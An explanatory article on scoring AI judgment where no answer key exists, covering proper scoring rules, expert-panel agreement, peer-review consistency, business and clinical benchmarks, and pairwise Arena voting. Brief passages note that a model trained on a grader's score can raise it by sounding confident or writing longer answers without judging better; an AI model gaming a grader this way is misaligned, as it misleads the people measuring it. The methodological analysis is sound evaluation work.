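# Evaluating AI judgment on questions whose correct answers cannot be known

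## What it means to score judgment without an answer key

Testers usually give an AI system questions whose correct answers they already know, and score it by the share of its responses that match. Researchers call these correct answers the answer key, or the ground truth. This method works for arithmetic, exam questions and most programming tasks, but not for questions whose correct answers nobody knows. People increasingly ask AI systems for judgments of this kind, such as forecasts for the next decade, estimates of what a policy achieved, business and moral advice, and research that no reader can check in full. Psychologists, weather forecasters and statisticians faced the same problem long ago when scoring human judgment, and much of what AI researchers now use comes from them.

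Suppose a regional health authority asks an AI system whether to close the maternity ward in the smaller of its two hospitals. Births would move to the larger hospital, which has specialists on duty at night, but some families would have to drive forty minutes longer. The system returns a sixty-page analysis that recommends closure and gives a 70% chance that the region's rate of serious birth complications will be lower in ten years than it is today. No examiner can mark this reply right or wrong. The forecast can't be checked for ten years, and if the authority closes the ward, nobody will ever see how the region would have fared with it open. Checking the analysis properly would take a team of specialists months. And the figures alone do not settle whether safer births justify the longer drive.

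### Four kinds of question

These obstacles differ, and they call for different methods.

A late question, such as the one behind the 70% forecast, has an answer that arrives later. In ten years somebody can look up the complication rate and score the forecast. Forecasters call this moment the resolution of the question. The wait is a serious drawback, because the authority has to decide now and the model that made the forecast will be long out of use by the time the question resolves.

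An unobservable question concerns something that no one can ever see, such as the number of complications the region would have had if the ward had stayed open, so waiting does not help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses a current example, which is how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The answer depends on a comparison with an Anthropic that did the same work in the same months without AI, and no such company exists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access, but it still reports that much of the confidential evidence allowed several plausible interpretations and left researchers on both sides with significant uncertainty. An experiment could withhold AI from randomly chosen staff and compare their output with that of their colleagues. This would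 give a useful estimate for certain tasks over a certain period, but it would not show what the whole company would have done without AI.

An uncheckable question already has an answer, but nobody can verify it with reasonable effort. Whether the sixty-page analysis contains a serious error is one such question. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe a condition in which people cannot reliably write questions hard enough for the best models, practically verify a reference answer that a model proposes, or assess a long answer as a whole. Their example is a 50-page proof. People can often decide whether one disputed step follows from the step before it, even when they cannot certify the whole proof. A confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong, but a failed search for errors does not show that it is right. The same limit applies to *UQ*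 (2025), a test made up of unsolved questions, whose automatic validators are not expected to prove answers right and serve only to rule out false ones.

"At reasonable cost" matters in this definition because questions can move from one kind to another as tools improve. Even a very long proof becomes checkable if someone writes it in a language that lets a computer check every step, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what everybody took it to mean.

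Two people may agree on every figure in an analysis and still disagree about whether safer births justify a drive that is forty minutes longer. Contested questions like this have no agreed fact to check answers against, only standards of good judgment, such as considering everyone the decision affects, or giving the same answer when the wording changes but the substance does not.

The maternity ward case includes all four kinds. A single score for the system's reply would combine a forecast that someone can eventually check with a moral judgment that no one can, and a reader could not tell which of the two accounted for the score.

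### Correspondence and coherence

Without an answer key, judgment has to be scored by some other standard. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, credits the psychologist Kenneth Hammond with a useful distinction between correspondence and coherence. Correspondence means that a judgment fits the facts, as when a forecaster predicts rain and it rains. Coherence means that a person's judgments fit each other, or a rule such as the laws of probability.

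Coherence is useful in practice because a tester can check it today. Suppose the AI system gives a 70% chance that complications will fall and, in a separate conversation, a 45% chance that they will stay level or rise. These figures add up to 115%, so the tester knows ten years before the outcome that at least one is wrong, though not which. Answers of 70% and 30% would have been coherent, but so would 20% and 80%, or 99% and 1%, so coherence doesn't show whether the judgments have anything to do with the world.

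Hammond also held that how good people's judgment looks depends on the standard used to score it. Experiments that checked answers to word problems against the rules of probability tended to make human judgment look poor, while experiments that compared predictions with actual events often made it look fairly competent. Researchers who did not say which standard they used seemed to contradict each other when they had measured different things. Claims that an AI system has "good judgment" can cause the same confusion.

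Both standards eventually apply to a late question. Correspondence makes sense in principle for an unobservable question, since something would have happened, but nobody can test it directly. Correspondence may not make sense at all for a contested question.

### What a score contains

A tester without an answer key has to score a proxy, which is something measured in place of correctness. Proxies include agreement with experts, readers' preferences, and the absence of contradictions.

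In the worst case, a proxy calculated without any correct answers reveals nothing about correctness. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves this for calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right (a calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it attaches 70% confidence). The proof compares two hypothetical worlds, one where the model is perfectly calibrated and one where its confidence is off by as much as the assumptions allow. The questions, the model's answers, its stated confidence and any other signal it gives are identical in both, so a method that never sees a correct answer must return the same estimate of calibration error in both. In at least one world, that estimate must be off by at least half the difference between the two worlds' true calibration errors. When that difference is as large as the theorem allows, the estimate is off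 by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result also applies when a second AI model grades from the questions and answers alone, however capable it is and however many evaluations it performs.

This is a worst-case theorem, because its proof allows any relation between the answers and the truth. Scoring without a key can still be useful, since a real grader usually knows something about the subject, and one who can work out the answer independently in effect supplies the missing key. But the theorem does show that scoring requires some information about which answers are correct. Every method for scoring judgment without a key therefore relies on an assumption that ties its proxy to correctness, and the method is only as good as that assumption.

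In measurement theory, a proxy can fail by being unreliable or invalid. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Testers can establish reliability without an answer key by repeating the measurement, so reports on new scoring methods often contain good evidence of reliability and much weaker evidence of validity.

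A scale that is always off by three kilos still ranks people correctly by weight and shows correctly how much someone has lost since March, because the error cancels out when two readings are compared. In the same way, a score that overrates all AI systems equally can still rank them. The ranking becomes unreliable when the error differs from one system to the next, as the scale's ranking would if some people wore heavy boots.

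This kind of error arises when graders respond to something other than the quality they are supposed to judge. For example, they may give higher marks to replies in a confident tone, even though the tone does not make the judgment more accurate or sounder. They may also reward length, polish or agreement with their own opinions. The harm grows if a developer trains a model on the score, because the model can then raise its score by sounding confident without improving its judgment.

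It helps to think of any such score as a sum:

score = correctness + shared error + noise

A grader's score can be wrong because of noise, which varies haphazardly from one grader or one occasion to the next, or because of shared error, a mistake that several graders make together. Suppose a reply deserves 60 marks out of 100, but every grader adds 8 marks for its confident tone and is also off by a random amount, typically about 10 marks in either direction. A single grader might easily give it anything from 58 to 78. If 100 graders work independently, the random part of their average shrinks to about 10/√100, or 1 mark, and the average settles close to 68. A tester could then publish a result of 68, give or take 1, which would describe the graders' opinions precisely but overrate the reply by 8 marks. Ten thousand graders would bring the average even closer to 68, because more data reduces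 noise but not shared error, which only a different source of information can expose.

### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

Late questions allow something better than a proxy once they resolve, and the standard way of marking them also shows what it takes to stop people from gaming a score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. With *p* for the stated probability, *x* for the outcome and *n* for the number of forecasts:

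B = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

Lower is better. For the 70% forecast about birth complications there are two possibilities:

- complications fall: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- complications do not fall: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a sensible 70% forecast will look bad three times in ten. Scores therefore need to be averaged over many questions.

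The Brier score comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added the squared difference for rain to the squared difference for no rain, so the original scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice today's. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster made ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. On today's scale, the forecaster scored 0.095. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.21, though nobody could have known beforehand that 30% was the right constant to use.

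Brier worried that a weather forecaster might find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather, and might then report something other than what he or she expected. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to do it. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) gives the modern definition. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score.

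A little algebra shows that the Brier score is strictly proper. Let *q* be the probability the forecaster believes and *p* the one he or she states. The event happens with probability *q*, for a penalty of (1 − p)², and otherwise the penalty is p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot affect the last term, and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. This result depends on squaring the difference. Under a linear score, where the penalty is the plain distance between *p* and *x*, a forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects a penalty of 0.42, while one who believes 70% but announces 100% expects only 0.30. As Jolliffe and Stephenson note, forecasters under that rule always do better by pushing a forecast to 0 or 1, unless they believe exactly 50%. Under the Brier score, announcing 100% instead of 70% raises the same forecaster's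 expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score, judged by their own beliefs, when they report those beliefs honestly, even if the beliefs are poor. A good-looking score doesn't prove skill either. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that, among the large class of scores that average a separate penalty for each forecast, no proper score gives all unskilled constant forecasts the same expected score. If events happen 5% of the time, someone who always says 5% will average a Brier score of 0.0475 without any insight into particular cases, so 0.10 is a bad score on those events. On events that happen half the time, 0.10 is very good. A Brier score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of a simple alternative on the same questions.

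The formula also requires a value for *x*, which nobody can supply for unobservable, uncheckable or contested questions. A tester could substitute an expert panel's verdict without changing the algebra, but *q* would then be the forecaster's probability that the panel says yes, and the rule would encourage honest predictions about the panel.

### Why the problem is pressing in late 2026

AI progress is fastest and best measured where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where an automatic check can reward a model's successful attempts during training. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that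 the abilities of public models that bear on AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Even on tasks with checkable answers, comparing models with people is becoming expensive. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Testers can still score judgment by comparing it with the views of an expert panel, asking people which of two answers is better, or using an AI judge, a language model that grades answers. They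 can also use peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other respondents' answers. Other options are to grade the reasoning, wait for events to resolve, or check whether the answers are consistent with one another.

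## Agreement with a panel of experts

When nobody can look up the correct answer, a tester can use the combined judgment of experts as a proxy. The tester chooses the experts, collects their ratings independently, combines the ratings into one verdict, and scores the AI system by how close it comes to that verdict. For the maternity ward, ten obstetricians and health planners might each give a probability that complications will fall, and the tester would compare their average with the system's 70%. The method assumes that experts, taken together, are usually close to correct.

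In *ER-Reason* (2025), a test of clinical reasoning based on emergency room records, two senior physicians separately annotated each step of a diagnosis, a third settled their disagreements, and the consensus became the answer key. Contested questions need a different target. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) asked raters how much a short critique weakens a given statement of a moral theory such as utilitarianism, rather than whether the theory is true. People can often agree about the critique while disagreeing about the theory. A model loses marks whenever it ranks two critiques of the same text in a different order from the human rater, and loses more if the rater saw a large difference between them. The published ranking of models measures agreement with one person rather than a panel, because it uses only the ratings of the person who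 rated 946 of the 951 critiques.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest score is the share of questions on which the model and the panel agree, but it can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the panel and the model each say yes to 90 of 100 questions and agree on 84. Two respondents who said yes 90% of the time without reading the questions would be expected to both say yes to 81 and both say no to 1, so chance alone gives 82. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two respondents fill:

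κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The low figure is fair here because the panel answered no to ten questions, and the model answered no to only two of those. A program that always answered yes would agree with the panel on 90 questions, more than the model does, but would have a kappa of zero. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two annotators who sorted 25 items into corrected and not corrected also agreed on 84%. One put 13 items in the corrected group and the other put 11, so chance alone would produce only about 50% agreement, and their kappa was 0.68.

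Other measures, such as the commonly used AC1, define chance agreement differently. AC1 assumes that respondents seldom guess when most of their answers fall in one category. It puts chance agreement in the first example at 18% and gives a score of 0.80, compared with 0.11 for kappa, so readers need to know which measure a test uses.

Comparing an AI with experts also establishes less when the experts disagree with each other. Scientists who assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals had an agreement (AC1) of only 0.44 on whether a criticism was significant, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional team had an agreement (kappa) of 0.17 on the same 90 items, which the paper describes as too low to validate any judge, human or AI. *The Illusion of AI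 Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the extreme case in which two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease, so a coin flip will always match one of them.

### Working out the key from agreement alone

A plain average gives a careless expert as much weight as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates both the likely answers and each expert's error rates without an answer key.

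A simplified case shows how this is possible. Three raters answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. A and B agree on 74% of them, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Define a rater's skill as *s* = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for someone who flips coins and 1 for someone who is always right. If the raters err independently of each other, and as often on a true yes as on a true no, then for any pair

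2 × agreement − 1 = s₁ × s₂

The three pairs give 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two figures that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's skill, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Assuming the raters do better than coin flips, A's skill is therefore 0.8, which means A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation shows that B is right 80% of the time and C is right 70% of the time.

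The full method gives each rater an error table, which lists how often the rater chooses each answer when a given answer is true. It starts from provisional labels, such as the majority's choice, and uses them to estimate the tables. It then uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each label, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. Suppose yes and no are equally common, a rater who is right 90% of the time says yes, and two raters who are right 60% of the time say no. Yes gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and no gets 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so the method estimates an 80% probability of yes, even though most raters said no. Two raters provide only one agreement rate, which is not enough to estimate how accurate each of them is. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), whose two raters were language models,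 started the calculation from 400 labels assigned by people.

Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, applies similar reasoning to a community's beliefs, such as which illnesses its members consider contagious. Researchers use it to infer the shared answers and how well each person knows them. The community's consensus is the correct answer by definition, whereas a panel's consensus about birth complications can be wrong.

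Both approaches need errors to be independent given the truth. Once the correct answer is known, whether B got it wrong must not change the probability that C did. Suppose A is right 90% of the time and says yes, while B and C are each right 80% of the time and say no. If B and C are independent, the probability of no is 64%. If C merely copies B, their two votes count as one, and yes becomes the better answer at 69%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar case, in which the standard method picks the wrong label even when it starts from each rater's true accuracy. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that if errors can depend on each other in any way, agreement no longer determines the error rates, and an analyst can at best put bounds on them.

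Real experts easily break this assumption, because they read the same textbooks and many of them get the same hard questions wrong. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares Dawid and Skene's model with a related one called GLAD, which estimates the difficulty of each question as well as each rater's ability. GLAD helps with questions that are hard for everybody, but not with a mistaken belief that most of the panel learned from the same source.

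### Why adding experts stops helping

Dependence also limits plain averages. Let each expert's error have a variance (average squared size) of 1, and let the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. The variance of the average of *n* experts is

(1/n²) × [n + n(n − 1)r] = r + (1 − r)/n

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. At r = 0.3, ten experts reduce the variance from 1 to 0.37, a hundred reduce it to 0.307, and no panel reduces it below 0.30. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) expresses the same result as an effective number of independent experts, n/[1 + (n − 1)r]. Ten experts at r = 0.3 are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than 1/r, or 3.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work on survey sampling in 1965 and on combining forecasts in 1986. The idea also applies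 to AI judges, and the nine in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to little more than two independent ones.

A tester therefore gains more from choosing varied experts than from adding more of them. The average of ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.1 has a variance of 0.19, lower than a panel of any size can achieve when its errors correlate at 0.3. But *r* measures the correlation between errors, so nobody can calculate it without knowing the correct answers.

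Averaging removes noise, which makes it easy to misread comparisons between AI systems and individual experts. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), fifteen experts rated 71 civil service tasks. The average rating of several AI models had a correlation of 0.89 with the experts' average, while individual experts' mean correlation with that average was 0.66. The models' average came closer to the consensus partly because it was an average, so its higher correlation does not show that it is a better judge than the experts.

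### Two committees, the same papers

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested whether a second expert panel would choose the same papers as the first. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) estimates that half of the variation in scores, after correction for harsh and lenient reviewers, came from opinions particular to individual reviewers.

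The 2021 experiment was larger, with 882 papers, but the result was much the same. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, where random acceptance at the same rate would have produced 35.1%, a kappa of about 0.34. The committees agreed least on which papers were the best. They selected 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only three papers were on both lists.

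Reviewers seem to disagree partly because they notice different things. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 reviews and estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a large pool of reviewers would eventually raise. They also used an AI model to check concrete criticisms against the papers, and it classified 18.2% of the criticisms as clearly refuted by the paper itself. Some of those criticisms may have been fair when written, because the model checked final versions, which authors could have improved after the reviews.

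Pushing experts to agree may not make their ratings more accurate. Cortes and Lawrence warn that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references, and both would be wrong. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied another large machine learning conference, where the correlation between two reviews of a paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 in 2025 after authors replied and reviewers discussed. They then simulated similar score changes without giving the reviewers any new information. Agreement rose again, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The top 32% is defined by the view that reviewers have in common, since nobody can observe a paper's true quality. The real discussions may have corrected mistakes that the simulation left out, but the result is a good reason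 to collect ratings before experts talk to each other.

### Who counts as an expert

Testers often choose experts by qualifications and reputation. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues examined this practice in six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants first rated how well they expected each other to do on factual questions in their own field. They then answered five to ten such questions, whose answers the organisers knew.

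Participants largely agreed about who the experts were, and their ratings of each other generally followed years of experience. But a person's standing in the group was a poor guide to their accuracy. Across the workshops, the correlation between standing and the size of a person's errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 when participants answered privately again afterwards. A negative correlation means that people with higher standing were more accurate. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but nine of the twelve favoured the more respected experts, and a modest advantage could easily go undetected in groups of 13 to 25 people answering so few questions. The group's average after discussion was usually at least as accurate as its most respected member. A tester who has questions with known answers can instead weight experts by their results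 on those questions.

Discussion made the group more accurate in all six workshops, unlike in the conference simulation. Workshop participants could clarify what a question meant and share new information. They then answered again in private, without having to reach a consensus.

### A panel test of executive decisions

In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) applied the panel method to business judgment on a large scale. They recruited 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote 413 tasks based on real cases from their careers. Each task describes a situation at a European company and requires a recommendation. The expert who wrote it also made a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should contain. Six leading AI models answered every task. Two experts then graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored five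 general qualities from 1 to 5, checked the answer against the checklist, and ranked the answers. The evaluation took more than 4,000 hours.

A model solved a task if its quality scores averaged at least 3 and it covered at least 60% of the checklist. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the tasks, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 51.3%. The other four solved between 18.4% and 34.1%. For 33 tasks the authors also wrote their own answers, which other experts graded blind alongside the models'. The fair comparison uses those 33 tasks alone:

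| | Human experts | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 92.4% | 39.4% |
| Checklist covered | 94.9% | 54.8% |
| Average quality score (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.04 |
| Ranked first | 74.2% | 9.1% |

Two features of the design widen the gap. Authors had to rewrite each question or its checklist until a smaller AI model covered no more than 60% of the checklist on average, which took about 30 attempts per task. The tasks were therefore ones that one model had already struggled with, so 56.9% does not estimate how often AI gives good business advice in general. No similar filter removed tasks that people found hard. The people who wrote the human answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. The experts led by only 0.29 points on the general quality scores, which do not count checklist items. Their advantage is probably still real, because graders ranked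 the human answer first about three times in four. However, the same graders had marked the checklist and may have ranked with it in mind.

The graders often disagreed. Arnal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.34 for the explicit rankings, 0.35 for rankings based on quality scores and 0.43 for those based on the checklist. Ignoring ties, 0.34 means that two graders ordered about 67% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. One answer, a memo on whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy, received an average quality score of 4.2 from one grader and 1.8 from the other. Both found that it met only about a quarter of its checklist, but the checklist included a comparison of labour costs with and without expansion, which the question had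 not asked for.

Even so, the ranking of the models is solid. The ten harshest and the ten most lenient graders produced nearly the same order, and about 150 tasks would have been enough to establish it, because individual disagreements largely cancel out over many tasks. The study doesn't show whether the checklists describe good decisions, since nobody carried out the recommendations to see how they worked. The authors all work for a company, Sovrano AI, so a repetition by an independent group would make the comparison with human experts more convincing.

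### What agreement rewards by mistake

For decades, medical schools have used expert panels to score judgment under uncertainty, and their experience shows that such scores reward conformity. In a script concordance test, a student reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis, learns one new fact, and rates how much less or more likely it makes the diagnosis, from −2 to +2. The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test* gives an example with ten experts, in which six choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. These answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points. A student who gives the same answer as the lone expert therefore loses five-sixths of the mark, even if that expert is right.

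Cautious answers do well under this rule whatever the reasoning behind them. *Threats to validity* (Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, 2013) reanalysed one such test and found that someone who marked 0 for every question would have beaten most of the real examinees. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) tested the same strategy on three tests with larger panels, where it worked less well. It scored between 52% and 53%, compared with examinees' averages of 59% to 68% and 36% to 43% for random guessing. On one test it matched the average medical student. Removing most of the questions to which 0 was the panel's most common answer reduced the problem, but those questions test whether a doctor can recognise irrelevant information.

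Researchers have since given the same kind of test to AI models. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 63.6% on 750 questions and did not reach the level of senior doctors. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the low scores to overconfidence. That may be right, but this scoring gives extreme answers less credit on average, whether a doctor or a model chooses them, so a model's score depends on both how well it reasons and how it tends to use the scale.

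Scores also depend on who is on the panel. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* scored the same answers from 985 students against different panels of 20 doctors. The median score was 69.1 with a panel of trainee doctors, 67.1 with less experienced physicians and 65.4 with experienced ones. These differences are small, but they can be much larger when experts belong to different schools of thought. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to messages about mental health. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is full agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.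 Averaging their ratings may favour a reply that none of them would have chosen.

Shared blind spots affect the scores of the strongest systems most. If a panel's answer key is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a system with perfect judgment scores 80%, while one that copies the panel's mistakes scores 100%. Because a system loses marks whenever it is right and the panel is wrong, the method becomes less useful as AI systems approach and pass the experts' level.

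### Repairing the answer key

The usual remedy for disagreement is adjudication. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure in which a senior expert settles each disputed item, and recurring disputes lead to clearer instructions. When reasonable experts differ at a deeper level, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. Adjudication helps when somebody has missed something. Cooper and colleagues have raters discuss large differences and add a revised rating if one of them overlooked a point, keeping the original on record. Adjudication does little for the three psychiatrists, because a vote among them would mainly show which school of thought had more members on the panel.

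Testers can also treat an AI system's disagreement as a reason to check the answer key. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes how specialists with doctorates checked claims in AI-written research reports, including some hidden claims whose correct answers the researchers knew. The specialists were right on only 60.8% of the hidden claims, so a perfect fact-checker would have scored 60.8% against their key. Under a procedure called audit-then-score, an AI system that disagrees with the key must submit evidence. An auditor, who may be one of the same experts, compares this evidence with the original reasoning and corrects the key if the challenge is stronger. Testers score the system only after the audit. *DeepFact* (2026), the underlying paper, reports that three rounds of audits raised the key's accuracy on the hidden claims to 90.9%. The experts spent more than 400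 hours in total, about a third of it on the audits.

This is a large improvement, but the audits start from disagreement, so they may miss mistakes that the AI system shares with the experts. The key can also drift towards the reasoning style of the systems that challenge it, so *DeepFact* schedules a fresh expert review once updates exceed 5% of the verdicts. And because auditors need evidence to weigh, the procedure suits claims they can check against published research, even with some effort, much better than unobservable or contested questions.

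Where several answers are defensible, a tester can keep the spread of opinion instead of reducing it to one label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that, when more than one rating may be correct, the usual ways of comparing AI judges with people selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for multiple correct ratings. Suppose 12 of 20 experts would close the maternity ward and eight would keep it open. An answer key based on the majority view would mark "keep it open" as wrong. The tester could instead let each expert endorse every answer they find acceptable, or ask the AI system what share of experts would favour closure and score its answer by how close it is to 60%. The second option still rewards knowledge of what experts think, so a system would get no credit for finding an argument strong enough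 to change their minds.

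## Choosing the better of two answers

Two obstetricians who mark answers out of 100 may hold the same opinion of an answer but mark it differently, because one rarely gives more than 70 and the other rarely gives less. A tester can avoid this by showing them two answers side by side and asking which is better, because each grader's severity then applies to both answers. The second answer can also show a grader what the first left out, such as how often snow closes the road to the larger hospital. Graders can still disagree about which answer is better, as the EuroExec graders did when they ranked answers.

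A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer is good. Two analyses of the maternity ward may contain the same serious error, and one of them will still win. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 128,317 votes from Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types in a question, reads answers from two models, and votes for one or rejects both before learning which models they were. Voters rejected both answers 15% of the time.

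### From votes to ratings

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model a single score and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If A has score *a* and B has score *b*:

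P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so the formula amounts to saying that the natural logarithm of A's odds equals a − b. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards then usually convert the scores to the Elo scale, familiar from chess, on which a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds:

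rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(odds of winning)

Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one writes longer answers and wins 55% of the votes between them. Its odds of winning a vote are 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, so the leaderboard will place it 400 × log₁₀(1.22), or about 35, points above the other. With 1,000 votes, the 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from about 13 to 57 points, and with 100,000 votes it runs from about 33 to 37. More votes reduce the noise but not the advantage of length, because that error is shared across the votes.

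### Where one score per model fails

Giving each model a single score lets a leaderboard rank models that nobody has compared directly. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the formula implies that A beats C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 non-tied votes, although their results against a common set of other models implied 60.3%.

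Across all models, votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. The multiplier applies to the logarithm of the odds, so it turns a predicted 55% into 57% and a predicted 70% into 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for models of different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Voters declared a tie 44% of the time between versions of the same model, compared with 35% for unrelated models.

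The psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory of comparison offers an explanation. It assumes that the appeal of each option varies from one moment to the next, and that people choose whichever appeals more at the time. If two similar answers both use numbered lists, a reader who happens to dislike lists that day will mark both down, so the dislike cancels out and the remaining differences decide the vote. When two answers are very different, such passing reactions cancel out less and decide more of the votes. Bakshi and colleagues find that votes are more decisive when two models word and format their answers alike, which fits this account, but they cannot rule out that lasting differences between voters produce the same pattern.

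The failure hardly affects the leaderboard's order, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for it, the average model moved by 2.2 points. The failure matters more to a developer comparing a new version of a model with the old one. With about 260 direct votes between the two, the developer could measure the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other models leave an error of about 2.5 points, however many the developer collects.

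### What wins votes

Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much different qualities help an answer win. An AI model graded the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers calculated how a voter with average tastes would choose between two answers that differ in only one respect. The last column converts their percentages into rating points.

| Advantage of one answer | Share of votes it wins | Equivalent rating gap |
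|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 73% | 173 |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 57% | 49 |
| Longer by one standard deviation | 60% | 70 |
| Contains a table | 54% | 28 |

Accuracy affected votes the most overall, mainly because voters rejected bad answers. When one answer was good and the other perfect, a difference in length could matter more than the difference in accuracy. The AI grader's mistakes probably make accuracy look somewhat less important than it is, because voters who noticed an error the grader missed would seem to have chosen for some other reason.

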